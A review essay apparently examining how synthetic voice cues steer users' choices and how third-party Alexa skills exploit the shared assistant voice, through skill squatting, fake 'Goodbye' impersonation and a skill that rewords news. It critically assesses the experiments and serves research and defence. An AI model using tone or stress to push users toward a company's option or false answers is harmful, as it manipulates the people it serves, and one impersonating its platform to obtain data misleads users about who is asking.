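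A voice may also sound knowledgeable, but it is less clear how to produce this impression. Dubiel and colleagues cite studies that link a low pitch to competence and dominance, especially in men. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite work in which a higher pitch made speakers more credible and fast speech was more persuasive than slow speech. Preferences also differ between cultures and tasks, so a voice that sounds authoritative when it reads the news may sound pompous in a snack advertisement.

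No voice is completely neutral. Stressing some words helps people understand speech, and a perfectly flat voice would be harder to follow and less pleasant. An assistant that stresses the price of every product is using emphasis to inform, but stressing only the prices that favour the company is more suspect.

### Meals read by an older and a newer voice

Dubiel and colleagues tested whether people prefer a meal when a more natural voice describes it. They used three male American voices: Joey, an older concatenative voice from Amazon, and two neural voices, Les and William.

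| Voice | Type | Average pitch | Variation in pitch (standard deviation) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joey | Concatenative | 93 Hz | 13 Hz | 100 |
| Les | Neural | 122 Hz | 34 Hz | 150 |
| William | Neural | 133 Hz | 33 Hz | 180 |

First, 50 people rated the voices on how easy they were to understand, how enjoyable they were and how well they suited an assistant that suggests food. Joey scored significantly lower than both neural voices on all three, and the neural voices did not differ significantly from each other.

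Another 101 people chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs. One pair, for example, was grilled chicken with quinoa and grilled cod with wild rice. The researchers matched the meals in each pair on features such as whether they contained meat. In the control group, 28 people heard Joey read both meals. The other 73 heard Joey read one meal and a neural voice read the other, and the researchers varied which voice read which meal. Participants could replay the recordings.

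The people who heard both kinds of voice tended to choose the meals that the neural voices described (p = .033). This p-value means that if the voice had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3.3% of the time. The effect size, which Dubiel and colleagues call small to medium, was Cramér's V = 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Neither number measures the share of choices that the voice changed.

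The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The test used 146 observations, twice the number of people who heard mixed voices. It apparently counted each person twice, once for their neural-voice choices and once for their Joey choices. The second count adds no information, because someone who picked the neural voice's meal three times out of four must have picked Joey's once. Counting each person once would halve the test statistic, and the preference would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

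If the preference is real, its cause is unclear because the voices differed in many ways. Joey takes six seconds to read a ten-word description, while William takes just over three. Listeners may have been bored by Joey, found him harder to follow or disliked his narrow range of pitch. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because people who enjoyed a voice nearly always thought it suited the task too (the correlation was 0.91), and the people who rated the voices were not the people who chose the meals. A deep voice was evidently not enough, because Joey's was the deepest of the three.

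A more natural voice does not always help either. Dubiel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a virtual character more with a standard synthetic voice than with a neural one. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* reports that the voices that sound more human are not reliably the ones people prefer in conversation.

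### Whether people knew that the voice mattered

After choosing, participants rated how much seven factors had influenced them, including the ingredients, health, novelty and "the way the assistant presented the menu options". Presentation came last, averaging 2.95 out of 5 among people who heard mixed voices. Its rating was significantly lower than those for ingredients, familiarity and good past experiences, but not those for the other three factors.

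Dubiel and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate the influence of the voice, but the low rating could also be accurate. If the voice affected a few close choices and the rest depended on the food, people would be right to rate presentation as least important. The people who heard mixed voices also rated presentation as more important than the control group did (p = .017), so some of them may have noticed its influence. However, the control group was small, and the question about presentation was broad enough to cover the wording as well as the voice.

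A better test would compare each person's answer with how much the voice affected them. The researchers found a weak positive correlation (0.20) between how important people rated presentation and how many neural-voice meals they chose, but it could be due to chance. Four choices are too few to measure one person's susceptibility well, so the result is inconclusive.

The experiment also needed two voices in one conversation, but most assistants use only one. Dubiel and colleagues describe how a company could still use the effect, for example by transferring customers to a less attractive voice when they want to cancel a subscription. They also suggest that a company could slightly degrade a single voice while it reads the option the company doesn't want people to choose. They didn't test either idea, and they acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the effect in a commercial setting. *Dark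 Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, goes further than the evidence when it reports that synthetic voice cues "have a direct impact on users' choices".

### Asking for permission aloud

An assistant with one voice can still change how it says a single word. Leschanowsky and colleagues studied this in spoken requests for permission to use personal data, which voice apps on Alexa can now make. They preregistered both main experiments, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data.

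The first experiment compared spoken requests with written ones. Each of 343 British participants heard or read one request from an imaginary ride-hailing, fitness or recipe app. In the least intrusive version of the ride-hailing request, the app asked for a first name and pick-up address, and promised to delete them after the ride. In the medium version, it asked for a phone number and the address, which it would share with other European companies and keep for six months. In the most intrusive version, it asked for credit card details, which it would share worldwide and keep for ten years.

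Participants rated how likely they were to accept each request on a scale from 0 to 100. They were significantly less willing to accept the medium request when they heard it than when they read it (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen listener would be more willing than a randomly chosen reader about 36% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. Listeners also tended to be less willing to accept the least intrusive request, but this difference was not significant after correction. The most intrusive request showed no significant difference, perhaps because few people would accept it in any form.

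Listeners did not rate the requests as significantly more intrusive or less clear, so these ratings don't explain their reluctance. Their comments suggest some reasons. Several wanted the more intrusive requests in writing or with a link to further details, and one wrote that an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". In the online experiments reported in *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023), people likewise preferred to disclose information to a human by voice but to an AI by text.

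A company that wants people's data therefore has no obvious reason to prefer asking for it aloud, though it might change how the assistant speaks to try to recover the lost acceptances.

### Speeding up one word

In the second experiment, 594 people heard a request from the fitness app that ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". One group heard the whole sentence at normal speed, another heard "Decline" 20% faster, and another heard "Accept" 20% faster. The researchers expected the faster word to stand out less and people to favour the other one.

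The researchers chose the 20% change after two small listening tests. Speeding up a word by 20% did not make it sound significantly less natural, whereas slowing down "Accept" did. Many listeners could not tell a 10% increase from the original. Even the 20% change is slight. At the average pace of the recordings used to build the voice, "accept" lasts about 0.42 seconds, and speeding it up by 20% removes about 0.07 seconds.

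| Version of the request | Low intrusiveness | Medium | High | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words at normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% | 50.7% |
| "Decline" faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% | 55.1% |
| "Accept" faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% | 57.6% |

The percentages are the shares of people who accepted. A faster "Decline" went with slightly more acceptances, as the researchers had predicted. They also predicted that a faster "Accept" would reduce acceptances, but at medium intrusiveness acceptance was 16 percentage points higher with it than with normal speech. None of the differences within a level of intrusiveness was statistically significant.

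Leschanowsky and colleagues then combined the two altered versions and compared them with normal speech across all three levels. In this analysis, changing the speed of either word raised the odds of acceptance by about 49% (regression coefficient 0.401, p = .047), enough to move acceptance from 40% to about 50%. The estimated increase in odds rose to 56% (p = .036) when they accounted for people's decision-making style and interest in technology.

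The researchers merged the groups after seeing that both changes had effects in the same direction, and the merged result barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing data in several ways makes it more likely that some result will pass by chance. The experiment is better evidence against the original prediction than for the new finding, and Leschanowsky and colleagues advise caution. If the effect is real, one this large would matter to any company that asks millions of people for their data.

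The researchers suggest that two evenly spoken words prompt people to reflect, while an uneven pair leads them to fall back on habit. Many people habitually accept permissions, which would explain why both changes pushed choices in the same direction, but the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, the technique would only help a company that wants a "yes", and it would work whichever word the company rushed.

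Participants also rated how much they liked trying out new technical systems, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each extra point was associated with a 54% increase in the odds of acceptance, about the same increase as with the change in speech.

Participants also rated how much the speed of the two words had contributed to their decision. The average was 3.16 out of 7, with no significant difference between the groups (p = .241). This could mean that the altered speech influenced people without their realising it, or that it did not influence them at all. People who heard normal speech gave similar ratings even though nothing had changed, so the answers probably reflect guesses about the purpose of the question. Satisfaction with the decision also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .959).

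Participants answered by clicking a button and could replay the recording as often as they liked. Alexa's spoken permission requests time out after eight seconds, and a busy person without time to replay the options may rely more on how they sound. Participants also always heard "Accept" last. People in telephone surveys sometimes choose the last option they hear, but a slight tendency to do so here would have raised acceptance in all three groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

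### An authoritative voice in Mandarin

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects. They used a commercial Chinese speech engine to create female Mandarin voices that sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, each in a normal and an exaggerated version. They compared these with a neutral voice modelled on ordinary Chinese voice assistants.

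In a preliminary test, 24 people identified the intended style 72.2% of the time, far better than guessing among six options. They correctly told the normal versions from the exaggerated ones 55.7% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then tested the voices on 36 people, who completed shopping and question-answering tasks on a website.

In some tasks, the assistant used one of the special voices to promote a particular product or answer. In the question-answering tasks, the promoted answers were false. The researchers measured how often people chose the promoted option.

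| Task | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Exaggerated authoritative voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| Shopping | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight the shopping result in their summary as an increase of "up to +2027.6%":

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 × 100 = 2,027.6%

The calculation is correct, but the increase is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product when the neutral voice described it. The percentages are consistent with 1, 12 and 21 people out of 34. If two people had chosen the product in the neutral condition, the increase would have been 950%, and with three it would have been 600%. Vote manipulation power (VMP), the measure Epstein and colleagues used for political answers, is inflated in the same way when few people initially support the favoured side.

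Percentage points are a better guide here than relative increases. The exaggerated authoritative voice raised selection by 58.8 points in shopping, and the normal version raised it by 54.6 points in question answering. These effects are similar in size, although the relative increases are 2,027.6% and 240.5%. Both effects are so large that there is reason to doubt they would hold generally, because advertisers would have noticed long ago if a tone of voice could reliably change the choices of more than half of all listeners.

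### Why the Mandarin results are hard to interpret

Differences between the products may have produced part of the effect. Participants heard different material in each round, and the product that only 2.9% of people chose must have been less attractive than the alternatives, since people picking at random would have chosen it far more often. If the product in the authoritative condition happened to be better, more people would have chosen it whatever voice described it. The researchers rotated the materials to prevent this, but 36 people may be too few for the differences to even out.

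In question answering, the neutral voice was supposed to be the same in every comparison, but the share of people who chose the promoted answer after hearing it varied. It was 22.7% in the comparison with the authoritative voice, 27.2% with the emotional voice and 34.8% with the friendly voice. Chance or differences in the materials probably caused these gaps.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted some of the wording to suit each voice, so that the speech would sound coherent. They describe these changes as minimal, but even a few changed words make it hard to tell whether people responded to the tone or the wording. For example, an authoritative voice might say that a product "is" the best choice where a friendly one says "you'll love it", and the firmer claim could also persuade people in print.

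The voices did not always match their descriptions either. The friendly voice was supposed to have a raised pitch, but its normal version averaged 225 Hz, lower than the neutral voice (248 Hz) and the normal authoritative voice (238 Hz). The labels are therefore a better guide to what listeners thought of each voice than to what a designer would have to change to reproduce it.

Some of the special voices backfired. On a seven-point scale, an urgent voice lowered participants' trust in false answers from 4.78 to 3.85. A friendly voice, which one participant said "felt too casual for the context", lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. In shopping, the urgent voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.50 to 3.74 at normal strength, but the exaggerated version lowered it to 3.24. These effects are far smaller than the headline figure and probably closer to what a change of tone can do.

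The voice also seemed to matter after a purchase. When the assistant tried to discourage returns and bad reviews, trust ratings rose from 3.29 to 3.85 with a friendly voice. One participant said a sincere tone made them less likely to leave negative feedback. This could be useful to companies because making an apology sound warmer costs less than giving a refund.

### What the Mandarin listeners noticed

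Zhang and colleagues say that the voices often worked without people consciously detecting the manipulation, but their interviews suggest that some participants were aware of the voice's influence. When asked to identify the voices after the experiment, participants answered correctly 76.1% of the time. Many also named the voice as a reason for their decisions, and six said it often mattered more than the content, including one who said, "Tone dominates over content; it drives purchase decisions."

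Most of them did not suspect that anyone had chosen the tone to steer them. The few who noticed the voice changing thought this was normal for shopping or news. Whether a tone that people can hear, but whose purpose they miss, counts as hidden influence depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues would probably say that it does if the listener could not easily have worked out what the tone was for.

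People's stated preferences also didn't match their choices. For shopping, participants said they wanted lively, warm voices, and one asked for one that was "not overly authoritative". Yet selection increased most with the authoritative voice. Either people misjudged what influenced them, or much of the increase came from the products rather than the voice.

### Comparing the three experiments

The experiments look at different changes in the voice, so they can't confirm or refute one another directly.

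| | Dubiel and colleagues | Leschanowsky and colleagues, second experiment | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101, of whom 73 heard mixed voices | 594 | 36 |
| What changed | The whole voice, including pitch and pace | The speed of one word | The speaking style, and sometimes the wording |
| Choice | More appealing meal | Accept or decline a data request | Product or answer |
| Main result | Preference for neural voices' meals (V = 0.27) | About 49% higher odds of accepting, after merging groups | Up to 58.8 points more for the promoted option |
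| Awareness | Presentation rated low, but higher than in the control group | No difference between groups | Many said the voice mattered |

The largest effect came from the least controlled experiment, while the evidence for any effect was weakest in the most tightly controlled one. This is partly because changing a whole speaking style is a much bigger change than seven hundredths of a second. But the largest figure also deserves the least confidence, because small samples and loose controls tend to exaggerate results.

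None of these experiments tested the coffee example, in which an assistant keeps the words and voice the same but stresses one of two products. Owens and colleagues identified this technique as a risk of voice interfaces but did not measure its effect on choices.

Future experiments could also test which feature of the voice matters. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) changed pitch variation, loudness and duration independently and played the results to 66 people. Each of the 24 sentences had eight versions, one for every combination of the three features, and nobody heard the same sentence twice. The study asked about sarcasm, but the same design would show whether Joey lost because of his slow pace or his flat pitch.

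Small effects would still be valuable to a company with many customers. An experiment with a few hundred people can easily miss a difference of two percentage points. A company that randomly varied the stress in a million offers could detect a difference of a few tenths of a point, and it could keep whichever version sold more without knowing why it worked. These papers contain no evidence that any assistant maker has done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the transcripts would look the same and they would need recordings of many offers.

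Background noise could weaken or strengthen these effects. In all three experiments, people listened on a computer and had little else to do. Someone with a tap running probably wouldn't register a slightly shorter word, but might miss an option entirely if the assistant said it quickly and quietly.

### Whether speech persuades more than text

Experiments only partly support the view that an assistant becomes more persuasive as soon as it speaks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) takes this view, arguing that the move from text to voice brings a "discontinuous jump in risk" because a synthetic voice seems more like a person than text does, even when listeners know it is artificial.

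*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports a study in which 212 people used an assistant that recommended a camera. One version matched its prosody to what the user already knew, as speakers naturally do. For example, if a customer has asked for a light camera, a salesperson will say that this one is light and *waterproof*, stressing the new information. People who heard the matched prosody liked the brand more than people who read text. They also found the assistant more human-like and more attentive to them personally, which seemed to explain the difference.

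That comparison shows an advantage over text but doesn't establish one over an ordinary synthetic voice. It suggests that speech may need to reach a certain quality before it persuades people better than text.

In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) report a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used a Dutch-speaking assistant by voice, by voice with the conversation shown on a screen, or by text. People thought the text version was more human-like, and this was associated with a better opinion of the brand and a greater intention to buy. The researchers had expected the voice to seem more human, as it had in an earlier study by another group.

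The same experiment raises doubts about whether a spoken sales pitch is harder to notice than a written one. Ischen and colleagues had considered that following speech might leave people with less attention for spotting an attempt to sell them something. Speech was more demanding than text, but the extra effort was associated with greater awareness of the sales attempt, perhaps because having to concentrate made people more critical.

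Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* describes another experiment, in which 180 people evaluated recommendations from a smart speaker, a talking phone or text on a phone. People found text the most persuasive and were most worried about security when the recommendation came from a smart speaker. They responded to written scenarios, though, so their answers may reflect their general opinion of smart speakers more than the effect of hearing one.

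In other studies, voice was more persuasive than text. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite experiments in which people found voice messages more credible than text even when the messages had accuracy problems, and felt more positive about a new technology after hearing about it than after reading about it. In the experiments by Mariadassou and colleagues described earlier, people also followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones.

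The quality of the voice probably explains some of this disagreement. Neural voices have improved quickly, and an assistant that seemed less human than text in 2022 might not now. The difficulty of the message may explain more of it. A permission request with four or five conditions is harder to follow by ear than a recommendation to buy one camera, and people who feel they have missed something may refuse as a precaution. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can like a brand more after hearing about it but still put off buying it.

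If this explanation is right, speech should have the greatest advantage over text when the assistant makes a single simple suggestion in a good voice, which is how assistants usually sell things. Researchers could test this by giving people the same offers in speech and text, and varying the quality of the voice and the number of facts in the offer. They would also need to measure purchases, because most of these experiments asked only about attitudes or intentions.

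Studies of chatbot conversations do not fill this gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers only written conversation and cautions that spoken conversation differs in many ways. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked about politics with AI agents by phone, but the experiment compared male and female voices, not speech with text. The male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall.

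## Why people trust a familiar voice, and who may be speaking through it

The people in the voice experiments listened to a stranger for a few minutes, while the woman with the coffee pods has heard her assistant every morning for years. If she has come to trust its voice, she may also trust whatever it says, even when a company she has never heard of wrote the question or claim.

### Responding to a machine as if to a person

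People tend to treat talking machines as social partners. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued this in 1996, and *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues* (Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken, 2025) applies their argument to voice assistants. People carry over habits and expectations from human conversation, and give assistants roles such as helper or friend. They also tend to regard the assistant as the source of what it says, whereas they regard a telephone as a channel for someone else's words. Someone who regards Alexa as the source has less reason to wonder who wrote its answers.

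Sharing a home with an assistant may strengthen this response. Greussing and colleagues cite research in which people treated Alexa as a family member and asked for "her" opinion. They also cite a study in which people who had a more personal relationship with the assistant used it more for practical tasks, such as finding information. Neither result shows that closeness makes people believe what they hear. People may grow fond of a device because they find it useful.

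In 2022, Greussing and colleagues surveyed 803 regular users of voice assistants in Germany, asking them to imagine an assistant answering questions about climate change, COVID-19 or politics and to rate the importance of its qualities from 1 to 7. On average, respondents rated naming sources 5.3 and admitting what is unknown or uncertain 5.2. They wanted impartial, transparent and useful information, roughly what people want from journalists. But people can want impartiality without trusting that they are getting it, and the survey did not test whether anyone acted on an answer.

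People also respond less strongly to emotion in a synthetic voice than in a human one. One study took neutral sentences spoken by a person and by Alexa and used the same method to make both voices sound happier. The 99 American listeners heard both as more positive and excited, but the change was larger for the human voice.

Trust also does not always lead to compliance. In the battery experiment described earlier, shoppers who had read a favourable report trusted the assistant more than those who had read nothing, but fewer of them took its first offer. There is better evidence for the concern that people may not know whom they are trusting.

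### Whether users know who is asking

An outside company usually runs its skill on its own computers. The company sends text to Amazon, and Alexa reads it aloud, typically in the same voice it uses for everything else. If the woman opens a coffee shop's skill and Alexa asks for her name, her answer goes to the shop.

Amazon does not program everything Alexa says, but many people think it does. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 237 people, 103 of them American university students and 134 of them workers on Mechanical Turk. Before explaining anything about skills, the researchers asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says, and 62.4% thought it did.

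The researchers then showed participants two videos. In one, a man adds a rubber ball to his Amazon cart, and only Amazon receives that information. In the other, he opens a bedtime-story skill that asks his name and answers "Benji". Both Amazon and the skill's developer receive the name, but 41.4% of participants thought only Amazon did.

Next, the researchers explained the difference between Amazon's own functions and outside skills, and excluded anyone who failed a test on it. They then played more clips and asked who was behind each one. One showed a skill the researchers had built to imitate a parental-controls setting, which Alexa did not offer by voice. Another was a fake warning about the Wi-Fi connection. The table compares everyone with the 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day.

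| Response | All participants | Frequent owners |
|---|---|---|
| Thought only Amazon knew about the ball (correct) | 46.8% | 65.9% |
| Thought only Amazon knew the name (wrong) | 41.4% | 56.1% |
| Explained that the skill could receive the name directly | 25.0% | 12.2% |
| Recognised a baseball-scores skill as an outside skill | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Recognised the parental-controls skill as an outside skill | 3.0% | 4.9% |
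| Believed the fake Wi-Fi warning | 88.6% | 92.7% |

Major and colleagues were surprised that experienced users often did worse. The two videos suggest a reason. Owners who used their device often were more likely to answer "only Amazon" both times, which was right for the video about the ball and wrong for the one about the name. They seem to have been readier to assume that Amazon was the only company involved, rather than worse at understanding the device in general. A person who hears one voice all day could easily form that impression.

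However, the survey can't show that daily use caused it. All 41 frequent owners came from Mechanical Turk, so something else about the Mechanical Turk workers could explain the results. About three-quarters of them owned an Alexa device, compared with a fifth of the students. The difference between owners and non-owners only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .0496), while the difference between the two recruitment groups was much clearer (p = .00002). The paper presents very small p-values as evidence that answers did not depend on how people were recruited or how often they used Alexa, but such values indicate the opposite.

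### How people judge what they hear

When Major and colleagues asked students why they had believed or doubted a message, the students mostly wrote about whether the function made sense for Alexa and whether the message sounded right. One wrote "I've heard this one before" about a message the researchers had invented. Nobody mentioned the device's coloured light, which Amazon uses to mark some of Alexa's own functions and which outside skills can't control.

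People can judge by plausibility only if they know what the assistant can do. At the time, users could not mute an Echo by voice, but 90.7% thought they could, so a false setting for parental controls seemed reasonable. 88.6% correctly thought that they could not change their Amazon password by voice, so a skill that offered to do so would probably make them suspicious.

A different voice may also help people recognise that a skill comes from outside Amazon. Most participants (79.7%) recognised this about a skill for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which played the recorded voice of the show's host, Alex Trebek. But the name of a famous television programme is also a strong clue. To tell the effect of the voice from that of the name, researchers would have to play the same quiz in Trebek's voice and in Alexa's.

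Later research found the same confusion among active Alexa users. In *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* (2022), Sabir and colleagues asked users to listen to real skills and interact with them through the official app. Most wrongly assumed that Amazon had developed the third-party skills, and most could not tell which skills a spoken request would open.

Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Really Know Alexa?*, connect this mistake to trust. They surveyed 124 Alexa users about the screens where skills request access to information such as an address or phone number. Most understood the permissions, partly from using phone apps, but 71% thought Amazon was making the request. More than two-thirds considered skills from other companies safe because they thought the skills were Amazon's or Alexa's own.

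In *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Alexa users, and about half still did not know that the skills they used belonged to other companies and received their information. One woman discovered this only when the interviewers asked her to look at her app. "I didn't know 'brown noise' was not part of Alexa," she said. The group was small, young and well educated, so the proportion may differ among other users.

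Some interviewees suggested the obvious remedy, which is to give outside companies a different voice. But when Sabir and colleagues had 160 people rate recorded examples of spoken privacy notices, the participants generally preferred to hear them in Alexa's default voice, before the skill asked for anything. These ratings measure preferences about notices, not whether people understood who was asking. They do suggest that companies would face some resistance from customers if they tried to make the change of speaker obvious.

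### Asking aloud instead of asking permission

A skill needs a customer's permission, which she gives on a screen, to get the name or email address stored in her Amazon account. But it can also just ask her for them, and if she answers aloud, the developer gets the information without a separate request for consent. An interviewee in *Privacy by Voice* objected that skills can "bypass that privacy settings menu by just asking you directly".

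Amazon's *What Is the Alexa Voice ID Setting Personalize Skills?* explains how Alexa can recognise members of a household by voice and give a skill a number for each speaker, so that a trivia game can avoid repeating questions a player has already answered. Amazon tells customers that it does not give developers recordings or voice profiles, or pass on personal information without permission. That promise applies to what Amazon shares, so it offers less protection to someone who tells a skill her age because she thinks she is talking to Amazon.

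Most interviewees were content to give harmless details this way, and some liked how easy it was. A workout skill, for example, has a good reason to ask someone's age. In the permission experiments described earlier, listeners were more cautious than readers about one request, but those requests spelled out what would happen to the data. A skill that just asks "What's your name?" gives a listener much less reason to hesitate.

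Estimates of how often skills misuse this opening vary. *Measuring Alexa skill privacy practices across three years* (Edu et al., 2022) tracked developers' practices from 2019 to 2021. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage reporting that conversations with about 35,000 American skills found 65 that asked for personal information. That was 35% fewer than in 2020, which implies about 100 that year.

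Sabir and colleagues cite a much gloomier analysis of 65,000 skills, in which 21.7% collected data in ways that their functions did not seem to justify. Skills made 18.6% of these requests aloud. The other study counted 65 skills that asked for personal information in conversation, whether or not they needed it, while the 21.7% includes permissions on a screen and depends on the researchers' view of what each skill needs. Neither figure shows how many people answered, or how many would have refused if they had known who was asking.

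Children may have even less idea of who is talking. Researchers built SkillBot, a program that automatically talks to Alexa's voice apps, called skills, and found 28 skills for children that contained inappropriate content or asked for personal information. They also found 581 spoken phrases that could open either a children's skill or one for a general audience, so a child who asked for the first could get the second. Many parents did not believe that the risky skills were meant for families, although Amazon listed them in its Kids category. The findings concern what children could hear, and don't establish that children trust Alexa more than adults do.

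### Skills with confusing names

A dishonest developer can exploit the same confusion by giving a skill a name that sounds like another skill's, which security researchers call "skill squatting". In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested Alexa on 11,460 recordings of English words by American speakers. Alexa made some mistakes consistently, so a developer could predict them and receive requests meant for another company, even when users clearly asked for the right skill. The researchers also showed that such an attack could target particular demographic groups.

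Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, measured how often a look-alike skill could open in place of the one a person asked for. They had five people read out the names of 100 Alexa skills and 100 Google Assistant apps. On average, Alexa misheard 31 names per person and Google misheard 6. The researchers then created look-alikes for a sample of the misheard names, and more than half of these opened every time someone asked for the genuine skill. The sample included only names the software had already misheard, so the result does not mean that half of ordinary requests were at risk.

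The researchers also tested the idea on the public. Amazon or Google approved every skill they submitted, including four that resembled a popular skill for playing sleep sounds. These versions were harmless, worked as advertised and had different welcome messages from the original. More than 2,699 people used the researchers' skills in a month.

Some of those people had clearly meant to open the original, because they asked for sounds that only it offered. Over three weeks, users also quit the look-alikes immediately far more often (0.33 to 0.73 times per user) than they quit a comparison skill with an unrelated name (0.06 times per user). Many people therefore noticed that something was wrong, probably because of the welcome message, which an impostor would also copy.

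Still, a person who asks for "sleep sounds" may not care who supplies them. At the time, 66 Alexa skills were named "cat facts", and few listeners probably minded getting the wrong one. Reaching the wrong skill is more serious when a customer wants her bank, because she may give the skill information meant only for the bank. The researchers avoided collecting private information, so their experiment measured how often people reached the wrong skill, but not how much they would have told it.

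Deliberate squatting seems to have been much less common than confusing names. Zhang, Mi and colleagues compared the names of 19,670 Alexa skills and found 4,718 with a risk of confusion. But *SkillFence* (2022) points out that skills can have similar names for legitimate reasons, such as doing the same task. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues examined 90,194 skills from seven national or regional stores and found no substantial abuse of skill squatting in practice.

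The same researchers did find gaps in Amazon's review. They were able to publish a skill under another company's name and change what it said after approval. Developers can change a skill's responses after approval because it runs on their own computers, and a reviewer sees only how it behaves on the day of the test. Amazon's approval is therefore a weaker guarantee than users might suppose. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) criticize the process in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*.

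### Skills that seem to have closed

People can see an app close on a phone, but on a speaker they usually have to infer it from what they hear. Zhang, Mi and colleagues surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, and 78% said they relied mainly on silence or a phrase such as "Goodbye" to know that a skill had finished. About 30% had had trouble closing one.

A malicious skill could therefore say goodbye and keep running. It might then pretend to be Alexa or another skill and ask for information, or record what people said nearby. The researchers showed that this was technically possible on both companies' speakers, but did not try it on the public. Of the 9,582 requests their sleep-sound skills received, 485 were to stop and 52 were to open a different skill. A dishonest developer could have used each of these requests to impersonate the assistant or another skill.

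This form of impersonation relies on the shared voice more directly than a confusing name does. After hearing "Goodbye", the woman believes that she is alone with Alexa again, and she can't tell otherwise from the sound of the next sentence. Google tried to prevent this by having its assistant speak in a distinctive accent and play short sounds when an app opened or closed. Zhang, Mi and colleagues imitated these signals without participants noticing, which shows that a separate voice protects users only if outside companies can't copy it.

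Both companies acknowledged the weaknesses the researchers reported. Google ended support for outside voice apps in 2023, so these results no longer describe its assistant. Amazon changed some of its permission screens after Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues contacted its Alexa team. The figures above come from tests on older software, so they are not rates for Alexa+, which interprets requests with different technology. But Alexa still has more than 100,000 skills, and people still can't see who is speaking.

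### News in a trusted voice

A skill can also mislead people without asking them anything. In *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin*, Sharevski, Babin and colleagues (2020) tested a skill that fetched news reports from a genuine source and changed a few words before Alexa read the reports aloud. A listener who trusted the source would have had no obvious reason to doubt what she heard.

The researchers invited 220 people to a laboratory in Chicago, supposedly to try out an Alexa skill for workplace safety news. Each person said, "Alexa, tell me the news today," and heard three headlines about American companies that had broken safety rules. Half heard that one company "faces major retribution" and that the government had fined another. The other half heard that the first company "gets off easy" and that the second had received "a slap on the wrist". Both versions described the same companies,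 injuries and $130,000 penalty.

The altered words strongly affected how people judged the government's response. Among those who heard the first version, more than 80% of the women and 77% of the men thought the response was adequate, compared with 25.6% and 34.4% among those who heard the altered version. The second group was also less likely to think the response had benefited workers and more likely to think it had benefited the companies.

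Participants had good reason to reach these conclusions. "Gets off easy" is a judgment on the penalty, and they knew little about the subject, like the people in the experiments on political answers. The first version was not neutral either, since "major retribution" sounds severe. The experiment therefore compared wording that made the penalty sound harsh with wording that made it sound lenient, and probably overstates how far an attacker could shift opinion by altering a plain report.

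The study is better evidence for the effect of wording than of a trusted voice, because nobody read the headlines in print or heard them from an unfamiliar speaker. The researchers also report that the skill worked regardless of how often people used voice assistants. If daily use built a trust that made people easier to mislead, heavy users should have been swayed more. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because every participant had used an assistant before and two-thirds were aged 18 to 22.

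The researchers enabled their skill only in the laboratory and measured opinions straight after a single bulletin, so they did not show that such a skill would pass Amazon's review, attract listeners or have a lasting effect. However, outside skills did read out material from well-known institutions. They found one that drew on the CIA's *World Factbook* but did not come from the CIA, and most listeners would have had no way to check whether it was quoting accurately. Bispham et al. (2023) observe in *Misinformation in third party voice applications* that methods for checking such apps were still at an early stage, and that an app can do harm by what it says as well as what it asks for.

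People misled in this way would have had trouble working out whom to blame. If a headline sounded wrong, a listener might suspect the news organisation or Amazon before the unknown developer in between. The same confusion can hurt an honest company when an impostor performs badly and customers leave poor reviews for the genuine skill.

### Partner services that no longer have a voice

Language models change who writes a voice assistant's replies. When Alexa+ uses a partner's API, the partner can supply just the facts, such as a price and a delivery time, and Amazon's software words the reply. This arrangement gives the partner fewer chances to slip in its own questions.

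Users also have a harder time noticing that a partner is involved. To reach a skill, people generally had to say its name. Now the woman can ask for a table on Friday without naming a booking service, and leave Alexa+ to choose one. If it replies, "The earliest table is at eight," she can't tell whether that means the earliest in town or the earliest at restaurants that use one booking service. She also can't tell whether Alexa+ chose that service because it had the most tables, because it was the only one available, or because somebody had paid, as with the sponsored suggestions described earlier.

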